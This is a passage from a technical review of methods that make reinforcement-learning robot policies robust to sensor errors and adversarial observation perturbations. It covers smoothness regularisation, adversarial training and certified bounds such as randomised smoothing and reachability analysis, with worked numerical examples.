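*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* switches between a small set of policies, based on the returns they earn in operation, to keep regret low. With five policies, episodes of 1,000 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret is guaranteed to be below 100 points per episode only after about 3,200 episodes. Waiting this long may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that occasionally drops a box, but not for an aircraft.

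The argument from probability fails for constant offsets, because a single unlucky draw affects the whole episode. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) tested this on policies that assemble objects with a robotic hand, after training with random position noise of 1 cm standard deviation on each axis. Performance stayed above 60% with random noise of 3 cm. But on a syringe task, a large enough constant offset made the policy perform worse than one that received no position estimates and relied on the hand's joint sensors. Such offsets can come from a slight error in a camera's parameters or from a mismatch between the coordinate frames of the simulator and the real robot.

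Korkmaz objects more to the choice of perturbations than to the search for the worst one. In the usual tests, the adversary knows the policy, its training and its perception system, and can alter observations in real time. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* tests simple image changes that require none of this knowledge. In BankHeist, rotating the screen by 1.4° removed virtually all of the policy's score, as did optimised perturbations. In JamesBond, shifting the picture by one pixel caused 87% of the possible loss of score, compared with 45% for optimised perturbations. Policies trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to several of these image changes than ordinarily trained policies were.

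These results show that a policy can pass a severe test that covers the wrong set of errors. They do not show that worst-case testing is too strict, because the changes involved lie far outside a budget of 1/255 per pixel. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests of several kinds of disturbance, and recommends stating the changes tested with every claim of robustness.

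If there is no attacker, the set of errors should come from the sensors. For the Turtlebot, a tester could combine ordinary random noise with constant offsets up to the calibration tolerance, and search for the worst case over the offsets while leaving the noise random. Offsetting each of the nine inputs by its full tolerance in either direction gives $2^9 = 512$ combinations. At fifty episodes each, that makes 25,600 simulated runs, few enough to test every combination. The worst offset may still lie between these extremes, but the test covers an error that could persist on a real robot for months. Neither random noise nor an adversary that changes the perturbation at each step represents such an error well.

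## Training policies to be less sensitive, and what it costs

Researchers have tried three ways to train policies to respond similarly to similar readings: penalising differences between the actions, limiting the slope of the network, and training on the worst readings within a set limit on how far they can be altered. In experiments, these methods reduced jitter or losses under attack, but often also lowered return when the readings were correct.

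### Penalising differences between actions

CAPS, the method of Mysore and colleagues, subtracts two penalties from the ordinary training objective $J$:

$$J^{\text{CAPS}} = J - \lambda_T\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\|_2 - \lambda_S\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\|_2.$$

The first penalty compares the actions for two successive observations. The second compares the action for an observation with the action for $\bar s_t$, which is the same observation plus random noise about as large as the designer expects from the sensors. The weights $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_S$ set how much each penalty counts.

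The two penalties address different faults. In the hand-worked network, the first penalty is zero as long as both inputs rise together, and only the second penalises sensitivity to noise that moves them apart. Grad-CAPS, from *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), drops the second penalty because smoothness over time had contributed more to smooth actions in the CAPS experiments. That makes sense for reducing jitter in a noise-free simulator, but it means Grad-CAPS does not penalise sensitivity to sensor error.

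CAPS had mixed effects on return. With DDPG on the pendulum task, it cut the roughness score from 0.048 to 0.007, but the return fell from −146 to −188 because the smoother policy took longer to reach its goal. With PPO on a simulated four-legged robot, it cut the score from 0.0061 to 0.0016, and the average return rose from 3,735 to 4,257. On a real drone, CAPS reduced power consumption by almost 80% compared with an earlier neural controller that relied on finely tuned rewards. Mysore and colleagues had also tried filtering the control signal, but filters behaved inconsistently when used with neural controllers.

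*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2020) proposed SR²L, a training method that penalises changes in the policy's action when its input is perturbed. Random perturbations can miss the worst direction, so SR²L uses ten gradient steps per state to search for the perturbation within ε that changes the action most. On two simulated robots, policies trained this way lost reward more slowly than ordinary policies as sensor errors grew, whether the errors were random or chosen by search.

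Kobayashi (2022) argued in *L2C2* that extreme smoothness everywhere would stop a policy from representing the best behaviour. L2C2 therefore smooths the policy only around each recorded transition, by shifting each input by no more than it changed in that transition. This can leave the policy sensitive to sensor errors. For example, if a robot drives parallel to a wall in a noise-free simulator, the side beam's reading stays constant, so L2C2 never perturbs it and does not penalise sensitivity to it.

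Kobayashi and Yamanaka found that the original L2C2 barely smoothed policies at all. Besides the bounded distance measure and the averaging over states, they blame the weighting, which was meant to be strongest for small perturbations. It depends on the largest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, which averages $n/(n+1)$. With 45 inputs that is 0.98, so nearly every perturbation counts as large and gets close to the minimum weight. Their 2026 version corrects this and replaces the average penalty with

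$$\mathcal{L}_R = T \ln \sum_i e^{\ell_i/T},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the weighted penalty for example $i$ and $T$ is the average penalty. Suppose three examples have penalties of 0.1 and a fourth has 3.7, so that $T$ is 1. The fourth then receives 92% of the weight in the training update, compared with 25% under simple averaging.

The new version produced smoother actions in all six combinations of task and algorithm, and higher returns in five. Kobayashi and Yamanaka also tested it on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Over ten trials, the smoothed policy followed speed commands about as accurately as the ordinary one, with lower joint speeds and torques and less mechanical work. When they doubled the sideways speed and removed the pauses between commands, the robot fell under the ordinary policy but stayed upright under the smoothed one.

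The perturbed readings in all these methods are artificial, and a real robot might never encounter some of them. Kwak and Hwang instead compare states that could have followed the same previous state. In their method, ASAP, the network also predicts its next action, and a penalty draws the actual action towards that prediction. A second penalty discourages rapid reversals, as in Grad-CAPS. The table gives their results with PPO; lower roughness is better.

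| Method | Hopper: return | Hopper: roughness | Walker: return | Walker: roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,902 | 1.71 | 2,654 | 1.76 |
| CAPS | 2,362 | 0.28 | 2,179 | 0.57 |
| L2C2 | 2,345 | 1.34 | 2,014 | 1.69 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,737 | 0.19 | 1,967 | 0.34 |
| ASAP | 2,691 | 0.18 | 3,128 | 0.35 |

Most of the returns have standard deviations of about 1,000, so the roughness figures are more informative than the ranking by return. Smoothing reduced a simulated robot arm's average error in a reaching task from 0.90 cm to 0.62 cm. When the arm had to lift a cube, the standard deviation of the return doubled, which Kwak and Hwang attribute to training runs that explored too little.

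### Limiting the slope

Lipschitz-constrained policies (LCP) penalise the slope itself. *DAMP* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to walk, adds this penalty to PPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GP} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\big\|\nabla_s \log \pi(a\mid s)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

The gradient measures how quickly the log-probability of a recorded action changes with the observation. For actions drawn from a bell curve with a fixed standard deviation σ, the penalty averages to the sum of the squared slopes divided by σ². The hand-worked network has slopes of 1 and −1 at (1, 1), so the penalty is 8 for σ = 0.5 and 800 for σ = 0.05. If training can also adjust σ, it can therefore lower the penalty by making the actions more random, without reducing the slopes.

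Despite its name, LCP sets no strict limit on the policy's slope, and it penalizes the slope only at recorded observations. A policy can be flat there and still change its action abruptly a few centimetres away. Kobayashi and Yamanaka found that LCP caused jitter on a double pendulum with noisy observations when they combined it with one of their two algorithms. They attribute the jitter to the tiny neighbourhood that the penalty covers.

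Building the limit into the network avoids this gap. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is its gain. Every layer then has a gain of 1, so with ReLU units the output can never change by more than the input does. But the method can flatten a network more than necessary. It would reduce the hand-worked network's true Lipschitz constant from 2.24 to 0.53, about half of what the limit allows.

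LipsNet rescales the policy's output according to its slope at the current observation. This requires extra computation for every decision, which Kobayashi and Yamanaka consider a poor fit for a robot's onboard computer. In Kwak and Hwang's Hopper experiments with the SAC algorithm, LipsNet reduced roughness only from 0.86 to 0.84 and lowered the return from 3,349 to 2,798. Adding ASAP's penalties to LipsNet cut roughness to 0.38 and raised the return to 3,105.

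### Different limits for different directions

A humanoid robot may need a soft hand and a stiff ankle, which a single slope limit cannot specify. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, derive separate limits from the stiffness that the designer wants in each direction. Their policy outputs target positions for the joints, and a simple spring-like controller with stiffness $K_p$ pulls each joint towards its target. For one joint, the combined stiffness is

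$$K_{\text{eq}} = K_p\,(1-\alpha J),$$

where $J$ is the slope of the policy's output with respect to the joint's position and α = 0.25 scales the output. Suppose $K_p$ is 100. If the policy ignores the joint's position, $J$ is 0 and the stiffness is 100. With $J = 2$, the target moves in the direction of a push and the stiffness drops to 50, while with $J = -2$ the policy resists the push and the stiffness rises to 150. A soft joint therefore requires a policy that responds to the joint's position. Pushing every slope towards zero would only leave the stiffness at 100.

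He and Nakamura penalise the policy when its stiffness exceeds the limit for any direction. They tested the resulting policy on a Unitree G1 humanoid. After a 2.5 kg weight tied to the robot's hand by a rope was dropped, the hand settled in 1.2 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for the baseline. When the robot stepped on soft pads, its body's rotation rate fluctuated about half as much as with the baseline.

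These gains would probably be smaller against a well-tuned baseline, because He and Nakamura removed the baseline's penalty on jittery actions and cut its other smoothing rewards to a tenth. They also did not test a single slope limit on the real robot. In simulation, the single limit accounted for most of the energy savings. Average energy use was 7.6 for the baseline, 5.1 with the single limit and 4.8 to 5.0 with directional limits. They write that the directional version used more energy than the single limit, which contradicts their table. Jitter in the joint speeds rose under both kinds of limit. The simulated hand also exceeded its stiffness limit, with a measured stiffness of about 400 N/m under a limit of 200 N/m.

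*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) limits the robot's motion instead of the policy's slope. Its method, DeCap, allows joint accelerations of up to 20 rad/s² in the arms but 600 rad/s² in the legs, because the legs must react to uneven ground. Once a limited quantity reaches 70% of its limit, training assigns a rising probability that the episode ends, which reduces the value of all later rewards.

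In simulation, the arms' action rate was 0.65 with DeCap, 1.76 with LCP and 1.72 with a policy trained with smoothness rewards. Panchal and colleagues report that, on a real G1, DeCap reduced the arms' action rate by a factor of 2.5 and their acceleration by a factor of 2.2 compared with reward-based smoothing. Limiting jitter in this way reduces wear whatever the cause of the jitter, but action rate and acceleration do not directly measure how the policy responds to a false reading.

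### Training on the worst readings

The third approach exposes the policy to harmful perturbations during training, or estimates their effects. It includes the three robust methods Chen and colleagues tested. SA-PPO's penalty works much like SR²L's, ATLA alternates between updating the adversary and the policy, and WocaR needs an extra network for its worst-case estimates. A fourth method, RADIAL, minimises an upper bound on the training loss under perturbation.

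Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, present a newer method, Advis, which estimates the return under attack from runs that PPO has already recorded:

1. Compute how far any perturbation within ε could move the centre of the action distribution in each recorded state.
2. If the recorded action was better than average, choose the centre within this range that makes it least likely. Otherwise, choose the one that makes it most likely.
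3. Divide the resulting probability by the original one, and multiply these ratios over a stretch of steps to get a weight $\rho_i$.
4. Use the weights to average the recorded returns $R_i$, and penalise any drop below the normal return $J(\pi)$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \kappa\,\max\!\Big(0,\; J(\pi) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \rho_i R_i\Big).$$

$\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a speed command has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a centre of 0.1, and perturbations can move the centre to anywhere between −0.1 and 0.3. If the recorded action was 0.3 and turned out well, the least favourable centre is −0.1, which makes the action 0.79 times as likely as it was without the perturbation. Suppose also that two recorded runs earned 100 and 40 and have weights of 0.5 and 1.5. The estimated return under attack is (50 + 60)/2 = 55, which is 15 below the normal average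 of 70.

Ten steps with a ratio of 0.79 each reduce a run's weight to 0.09, so long runs would count for almost nothing. Andam and colleagues therefore use short stretches and increase ε gradually during training. The estimate is not a strict bound, because it uses states from undisturbed runs and may combine worst cases that no single false reading could produce together.

The table compares six methods on three simulated robots, with each policy tested against 2,328 learned attackers. Each entry gives the return with correct readings, then the lowest return under attack. The last column compares each method's training time on HalfCheetah with that of ordinary PPO.

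| Method | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 | 1.9× |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 | 2.0× |
| ATLA | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 | 2.1× |
| ATLA with PA-AD | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 | 3.9× |
| WocaR | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 | 2.1× |
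| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 | 1.4× |

Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three robots, but its clean return was 27% below SA-PPO's on the Hopper and 25% below on the Walker2d. The Walker2d ranking is uncertain because returns under attack varied widely. SA-PPO did better than Advis on the Walker2d when returns were averaged over more than the strongest 2% of attackers. The table has no clean returns for ordinary PPO, but in Chen and colleagues' HalfCheetah tests, three robust methods had discounted returns 17% to 21% below PPO's.

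WocaR's collapse on HalfCheetah is surprising because the method lost little in Chen and colleagues' tests. Andam and colleagues trained each method without the SA-PPO penalty that earlier work had added to several of them. That penalty may have provided much of the robustness that researchers credited to the newer methods, although the larger set of attackers could also explain part of the difference.

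### Weaker against other changes

A policy trained to resist one kind of error can be more sensitive to another. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, compared ordinary Atari policies with policies trained by SA-DDQN, the DQN counterpart of SA-PPO. For each policy, Korkmaz computed the smallest perturbations that changed the action and split them into spatial frequencies. The perturbations for SA-DDQN policies were concentrated at lower frequencies, which are patterns that vary more slowly across the screen. This suggests that training had shifted the policies' sensitivity towards broad changes in the image.

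Korkmaz also blacked out one pixel at a time and recorded the loss in estimated value. In Pong, the loss was spread as widely as if about 2,500 pixels mattered equally for the ordinary policy and four for the SA-DDQN policy.

Training against perturbations can make a policy more sensitive to a uniform change in brightness, the broadest pattern possible. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel made a policy trained this way fail almost completely but hardly affected an ordinary one. If pixels run from 0 to 255, the smallest of these changes is only about three times the largest change allowed in training, which was one brightness level, so the training can make a policy worse just outside the range it covers.

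The same work also contains evidence against the claim that resistant policies are weaker. In BankHeist, blurring the screen caused 98% of the maximum possible drop in score for the ordinary policy and the RADIAL policy, but only 0.3% for the SA-DDQN policy. All three policies did very badly when the image was rotated or shifted. Korkmaz chose the strength of these changes for their effect on ordinary policies, whereas the claim rests mainly on tests that varied the strength.

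Korkmaz restated that conclusion in 2024, but the evidence comes from one author's experiments on Atari images. Results from robots with fewer inputs are more encouraging. Shen and colleagues' policies withstood both random and worst-case errors, and the smoothed Go2 coped better with sudden commands, even though its penalty did not target them. An error that lengthens every lidar reading at once would test Korkmaz's concern more directly.

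### When a limit is too tight

A limit on slope and a limit on change over time restrict a controller in different ways. Suppose a robot's speed command runs from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed), and the robot must stop when the beam ahead reads 18.5 cm. If a slope limit lets the command change by at most 2 per metre of distance, the robot has to start slowing down 68.5 cm from an obstacle, and it can use only 23% of full speed where the beam reads 30 cm. A limit of 10 per metre would let it keep full speed until 28.5 cm, but a 2 cm sensor error could then change the command by 0.2 instead of 0.04.

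Limiting how much the command can change between steps delays the response to a sudden event. If the command can fall by at most 0.1 per step, a robot that moves at 0.5 m/s and updates its command ten times a second travels another 22 cm before it stops. It would hit a person who steps out 15 cm ahead, however accurate its sensors are.

The experiments show the same conflict. He and Nakamura found that a single slope limit much below 2.0 made their humanoid unstable, just as the line-following robot with the lowest gain drifted off its line. When Kobayashi and Yamanaka increased their penalty on a task that rewards running fast, the robot moved more smoothly but received less reward. Kwak and Hwang suspect that the Hopper's return fell because smoothing weakened its response in states that require rapid changes.

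A single global limit on how sharply the policy responds to input changes cannot suit both an open floor, where a gentle response is enough, and the last few centimetres before an obstacle, where the action may have to change sharply. Local limits address this, but the designer must decide, or the algorithm must learn, where sharp responses are necessary. Kobayashi and Yamanaka still set the strength of their penalty by hand and leave automatic tuning to future work.

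### Which methods help with a later proof

A proof must cover every permitted reading, so it is easier if training has already computed limits that hold for all of them. Spectral normalisation provides such a limit directly from the weights. If the network's output can change by no more than its input, a 2 cm error on one beam changes a speed command by at most 0.02, provided distances are in metres and nothing rescales the output afterwards.

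RADIAL, WocaR, Advis and the version of SA-PPO that uses relaxations compute ranges that contain every output an allowed perturbation can cause. Training a policy to narrow these ranges also makes it easier to verify, because fewer cases remain undecided. But training narrows the ranges only at the states in the training data, and the competing goal of earning reward limits how much they narrow.

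CAPS, SR²L, L2C2, ASAP, LCP and ATLA rely on sampled perturbations, searches or slopes at recorded states. They can improve average behaviour considerably, and a flatter network may be easier to verify, but training can leave a narrow spike between the samples. Even methods that compute ranges do not by themselves certify a whole policy. Korkmaz found perturbations smaller than 1/255 that changed the actions of SA-DDQN policies, although those policies had been trained to resist perturbations of up to 1/255.

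## Proving limits on what perturbations can do

A proof can rule out perturbations more harmful than those a search has found, which the search itself can't do, but the proof holds only for the decisions it covers and under its assumptions. The easiest case to prove is a single decision at a single observation. A guarantee for a whole episode needs either thousands of recorded runs or a model of how the robot moves.

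### Acting on the best lower bound

A verifier may report that a 2 cm lidar error could flip the Turtlebot's action, but the robot still has to do something at that step. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore changed how the robot chooses. Their method, CARRL, works on top of a trained DQN. At every step it considers all true states within ε of the observation, computes a lower limit $Q_l$ on each action's score over those states, and takes the action with the highest limit:

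$$a = \arg\max_a Q_l(o,a), \qquad Q_l(o,a) \le \min_{\|s-o\|\le\varepsilon} Q(s,a).$$

Suppose the beam ahead reads 19 cm and may be wrong by 2 cm, so the true distance $x$ is between 17 and 21 cm. With $x$ in metres, let the scores be

$$\text{forward} = 2.31 - 60\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.19 - x), \qquad \text{left} = 2.28 + (x - 0.19).$$

| Action | Score at the reading | Lowest in range | Highest in range | Highest according to the relaxation |
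|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 2.31 | 1.11 | 2.31 | 2.91 |
| Left | 2.28 | 2.26 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

An ordinary DQN drives forward and hits the obstacle if the true distance is 17 cm. CARRL turns left because 2.26 is better than 1.11. It also certifies that the robot gives up at most 0.05 compared with the best action for the true distance, since no action can score above 2.31 and the left turn is worth at least 2.26.

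The last column shows the less precise result of a faster calculation. Computing exact score ranges at every step would take too long, so Everett and colleagues use a relaxation. The ReLU's input here runs from −0.02 to 0.02, and the relaxation encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines with a slope of 0.5. The lower line drops to −0.01, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Forward's score then appears to reach 2.91, and the certificate weakens from 0.05 to 0.65.

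The robot still turns left, which fits what Everett and colleagues found in a simulation of a robot avoiding another moving agent. For error limits below 0.1, a slower method with tighter bounds chose the same action in more than 99% of steps. Loose bounds therefore weaken the certificate before they affect the decision. They also keep the method fast. On cart-pole, a decision took 0.68 milliseconds instead of 0.24.

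In the cart-pole task, crafted errors of up to 0.075 cut the DQN's return from the maximum of 200 to 105. CARRL restored the return to 200 with an assumed error of 0.1. A much larger assumed error lowered the return again, and in the avoidance task the robot eventually fled from the other agent and never reached its goal.

For normally distributed sensor noise, Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to twice the standard deviation to cover 95% of cases. That is right for one input, but a scan with seven independent beams needs about 2.7 standard deviations for the same coverage.

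The certificate also assumes that the network's scores are correct. If the scores can be off by up to α, the certificate has to grow by 2α, but CARRL still chooses the same action. CARRL can therefore choose a collision course if the network scores it too highly.

Even with perfect scores, small losses per step add up. If the certificate is at most $c$ at every step, the discounted loss over the episode is at most $c/(1-\gamma)$. For $c = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 5, more than twice the 2.34 that the Turtlebot earns on a clear run.

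### Averaging over added noise

*Randomised smoothing* averages the network's outputs over many copies of the observation, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ added. This average can change only gradually as the observation changes, even if the network's own output changes abruptly. Because the method doesn't trace bounds through the network's layers, it also works for large image networks.

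*CROP* applies this to Q-values. Let $\tilde Q_1$ and $\tilde Q_2$ be the two highest averaged scores, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. The action of the averaged policy cannot change for any perturbation with an L2 size below the *certified radius*

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(\tilde Q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(\tilde Q_2)\Big],$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

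Suppose a policy that sees only lidar distances has scores between −1 and 3, and its average scores are 2.3 for forward and 0.3 for left. With σ = 2 cm, the radius is 1.4 cm. Because nobody can compute the averages exactly, *CROP* estimates them from 10,000 noisy copies of each observation. Allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence puts a margin of 0.049 on each average in this example, which reduces the radius to 1.3 cm.

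For scores of 2.31 and 2.28, the two margins together exceed the gap, so there is no certificate. Obtaining one would take about 107,000 copies for a single decision. With 10,000 copies, even the widest possible gap gives a radius of at most 2.25σ.

More noise increases the radius as long as it doesn't bring the scores closer together, and how much noise a policy tolerates depends on the task. In the Atari game Freeway, three policies trained to resist perturbations played as well as before at σ = 4, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Freeway is an easy test, though, since the player can do well by moving up most of the time. In Pong, the suitable range for σ was 0.01 to 0.03. The radius rose and fell with each rally and grew fastest as the ball approached the policy's own paddle.

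These guarantees hold for the smoothed policy. An engineer who certifies it and then deploys the original network without the averaging has no certificate.

### An adversary that watches the robot

The aim for a whole episode is to guarantee the return even if some actions change. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a simpler form of smoothing, in which the robot adds one fresh sample of noise to each observation and acts on the result. The adversary has a total L2 budget $B$ for the episode and can spread it over the steps as it likes:

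$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B.$$

For a single image, the standard proof compares two normal distributions of the same shape, one centred on the true input and one on the perturbed input. Their overlap limits how much the outcome can change. This comparison fails over an episode. Suppose a robot has to pass through two doorways, and the noise at the first pushes it slightly to the right. The adversary can see this from the robot's movement and use its perturbation budget at the second doorway only if the robot arrives off-centre. The second perturbation then depends on the first noise sample, so the perturbed observations together no longer follow a shifted copy of the original distribution.

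Kumar and colleagues prove that this freedom does not weaken the guarantee. They first show that an adversary gains nothing by randomising. They then move its budget step by step towards the start of the episode, and show that the worst possible case is at least as bad as before. What remains is an adversary that spends everything on one input of the first observation, for which the standard comparison works. If the smoothed policy achieves some outcome, such as reaching the target, with probability at least $p$ when nobody interferes, then under any such adversary

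$$P(\text{outcome}) \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is the best possible general bound, because a one-step game in which the policy compares a single reading with a threshold attains it exactly. Tightening it requires facts about the particular policy or system.

The probability $p$ is estimated from trial runs. If 9,500 of 10,000 noisy episodes succeed, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on $p$ is 94.6% at 95% confidence, which guarantees a success rate of 73% for $B = \sigma$. Even if all 10,000 episodes succeeded, the guaranteed rate would fall below 50% once $B$ exceeded 3.4σ.

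Smoothing can be applied without equations for the robot or the network, but it requires running many episodes. If the episodes are simulated, the guarantee applies only to the simulator. Running 10,000 episodes of 30 seconds each on a real robot takes about 83 hours.

### Longer episodes, weaker guarantees

A persistent sensor error uses part of the budget at every step. The table is based on the assumptions that σ = 2 cm, the success rate without an adversary is exactly 95% at every episode length, and one lidar beam is off by 2 mm at every step.

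| Steps | Total budget $B$ | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 cm | 91% |
| 100 | 2.0 cm | 74% |
| 400 | 4.0 cm | 36% |
| 1,000 | 6.3 cm | 6% |

Using the L2 norm makes this worse for robots with several sensors. An error of 2 cm on each of the seven beams over 100 steps uses up an L2 budget of 53 cm. A useful guarantee would therefore require noise of about half a metre on a lidar with a range of one metre.

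Kumar and colleagues ran into the same limit in Pong. They obtained useful guarantees for a single round of about 100 steps. In single-round Pong and in cart-pole, the smoothed policy's guaranteed average return was higher than an undefended policy's return under an actual attack. For a full game, played to 21 points, the guarantee was useless. Like Zhang and colleagues' bound on lost value, the proof has to allow for one early error that ruins the rest of the episode. In Pong, however, each round starts almost afresh, so an attacker would have to keep perturbing the inputs to keep winning.

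The smoothed policies withstood the attacks far better than the proof guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the bound was loose or the attacks were weak, because noise also makes it harder to compute a harmful perturbation.

*CROP* has a related bound for an adversary that may use a budget of ε at every one of $H$ steps. To guarantee the median return, it takes a lower percentile of the returns recorded without an adversary:

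$$p' = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.5) - \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt H}{\sigma}\right).$$

Its Atari tests used 500 steps. With ε at a tenth of σ, the guaranteed median is the return that only 1.3% of the noisy runs fall below. With ε at a fifth of σ, it would be the return that only 4 runs in a million fall below, which is too few to estimate from 10,000 runs. At 95% confidence, 10,000 runs are enough to certify an ε of up to about 0.15σ.

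*CROP* states that its proof does not hold against an adversary that adapts to the noise. Kumar and colleagues' theorem covers this case for the percentile bound, since a budget of ε per step never exceeds a total of $\varepsilon\sqrt H$.

### Following every possible action

A tree search gives a tighter bound when the system is deterministic. At each state, *CROP* uses the certified radii to list the actions that a perturbation within ε could cause. It simulates each action, repeats this at every state that follows, and reports the lowest return of any branch. In Freeway, this lower bound matched the return under an actual attack for a wide range of ε, so no tighter bound or more damaging attack was possible at those values. In Pong, the bound was above zero only for small perturbations.

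The search needs a simulator that can return to earlier states, and its result holds for one starting state. The number of branches can also grow exponentially. If a perturbation can flip the choice between two actions at each of 30 steps, the search must follow about a billion sequences. *CROP* searched 200 steps in the Atari games but only 10 in cart-pole and in a highway driving task.

Each certified radius comes from sampling and has a 5% chance of error. If the search relies on radii at $N$ states, the confidence in the overall result is $0.95^N$, which is below one half for 14 states and 8% for 50. *CROP* calls this acceptable because attackers can usually disturb only a few steps, but the worst-case claim allows a perturbation at every step. Lowering the error rate to 0.1% per state restores 95% confidence for 50 states and needs only 2.3 times as many samples.

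### When the average is the wrong target

An operator may care more about rare disasters than about the average return. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, published in September, certify the *exponential utility* of the return $R$ instead:

$$U_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big], \qquad \beta < 0.$$

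The more negative β is, the more weight low returns receive. As β approaches zero, the utility becomes the ordinary average.

Their method extends ReCePS, which Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*. Perturbations change how probable each possible run of the smoothed policy is, but the set of distributions they can produce is too complicated to search. ReCePS replaces it with a larger and simpler set, which contains every distribution within a fixed distance of the undisturbed one. If total variation measures that distance, an L1 budget of ε gives the limit

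$$\varepsilon' = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

Finding the worst case over this larger set is a convex problem whose dual has only two unknowns. Li and colleagues choose the two values using a small sample of runs, then evaluate the bound on a larger sample at 99% confidence. A poor choice loosens the bound but cannot make it wrong, because any permitted pair of values gives a valid lower limit.

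Suppose a policy earns a return of 10 in 90% of runs and 0, the lowest possible return, in the rest. With total variation, the worst-case distribution moves a share ε′ of all runs from a return of 10 to 0.

| Objective | No perturbation | ε = 0.2σ | ε = σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 9.0 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| β = −0.2 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| β = −0.6 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

Li and colleagues trained policies with different values of β and certified them on a simulated lunar lander, a cart-pole and a machine that an operator must repair before it fails. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than those trained for the average return, even when the bound was on the average return. The benefit had a limit on the lunar lander, where the bounds rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7 but fell at −0.8.

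The repair task suggests why. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear exceeds a threshold, and a risk-averse policy sets this threshold lower. A badly worn machine is then far above the threshold, so a faulty reading rarely prevents the repair. If the threshold is too low, the operator pays for unnecessary repairs.

The advantage was largest for large budgets, where the bounds are weakest. The lunar lander tests used σ = 0.05 and budgets up to 1. At a budget of 0.2, ε′ is already 95%, so the bound depends almost entirely on the worst runs. Training that makes the worst runs less bad would improve such a bound even if it did not make the policy's actions more stable.

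Li and colleagues assume that the adversary perturbs only the first observation, and attribute this assumption to Kumar's and Mu's groups. Kumar and colleagues instead proved that such an adversary is the worst case for a total L2 budget. Their theorem also covers an L1 budget, because a perturbation's L2 norm never exceeds its L1 norm. The certificates for both norms can therefore stand without the assumption. This argument does not work for Lp norms with p > 2.

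### Tracking the set of reachable states

If the robot's equations of motion are available, *reachability analysis* can track all the states the robot could be in. It starts with a set of states, computes every action the policy could take there under permitted perturbations, and applies the equations to get the next set. If no set up to the chosen horizon contains an unsafe state, this proves that the robot is safe for that long.

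The line-following robot with gain $k = 0.3$ moves according to $x' = 0.9x - 0.3e$. Suppose it starts within 1 cm of the line and its sensor errors are at most 2 cm. If $w$ is the largest possible distance from the line, then

$$w' = 0.9\,w + 0.6.$$

After ten steps $w$ is 4.3 cm, and it never exceeds its limit of 3ε, or 6 cm. A robot with 10 cm of free space on either side will therefore never leave that space.

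Such an exact calculation is rarely possible with a neural network. Plain interval arithmetic does not account for the correction always opposing the position. It gives $w' = 1.2w + 0.3(w + 2) = 1.5w + 0.6$, which reaches 126 cm after ten steps. This bound is too loose to prove safety, even though the robot is no less safe than before, and it gets looser with every further step. Practical tools track how the action depends on the state, which takes more computation as networks and state spaces grow.

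The result also depends on the model of the robot. If the drift without control is 25% per step instead of 20%, the limit doubles to 12 cm, and the robot can leave its 10 cm of free space. At 30%, there is no limit. A proof for the wrong drift is still mathematically correct, so the error would only show up on the real robot. Engineers can guard against this by proving the property for a range of drifts, which makes the sets larger.

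For guarantees about return, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed *reward martingales*, in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*. The idea is to find a function $h$ of the state that never promises more than the robot will earn. With discounting, it is enough that

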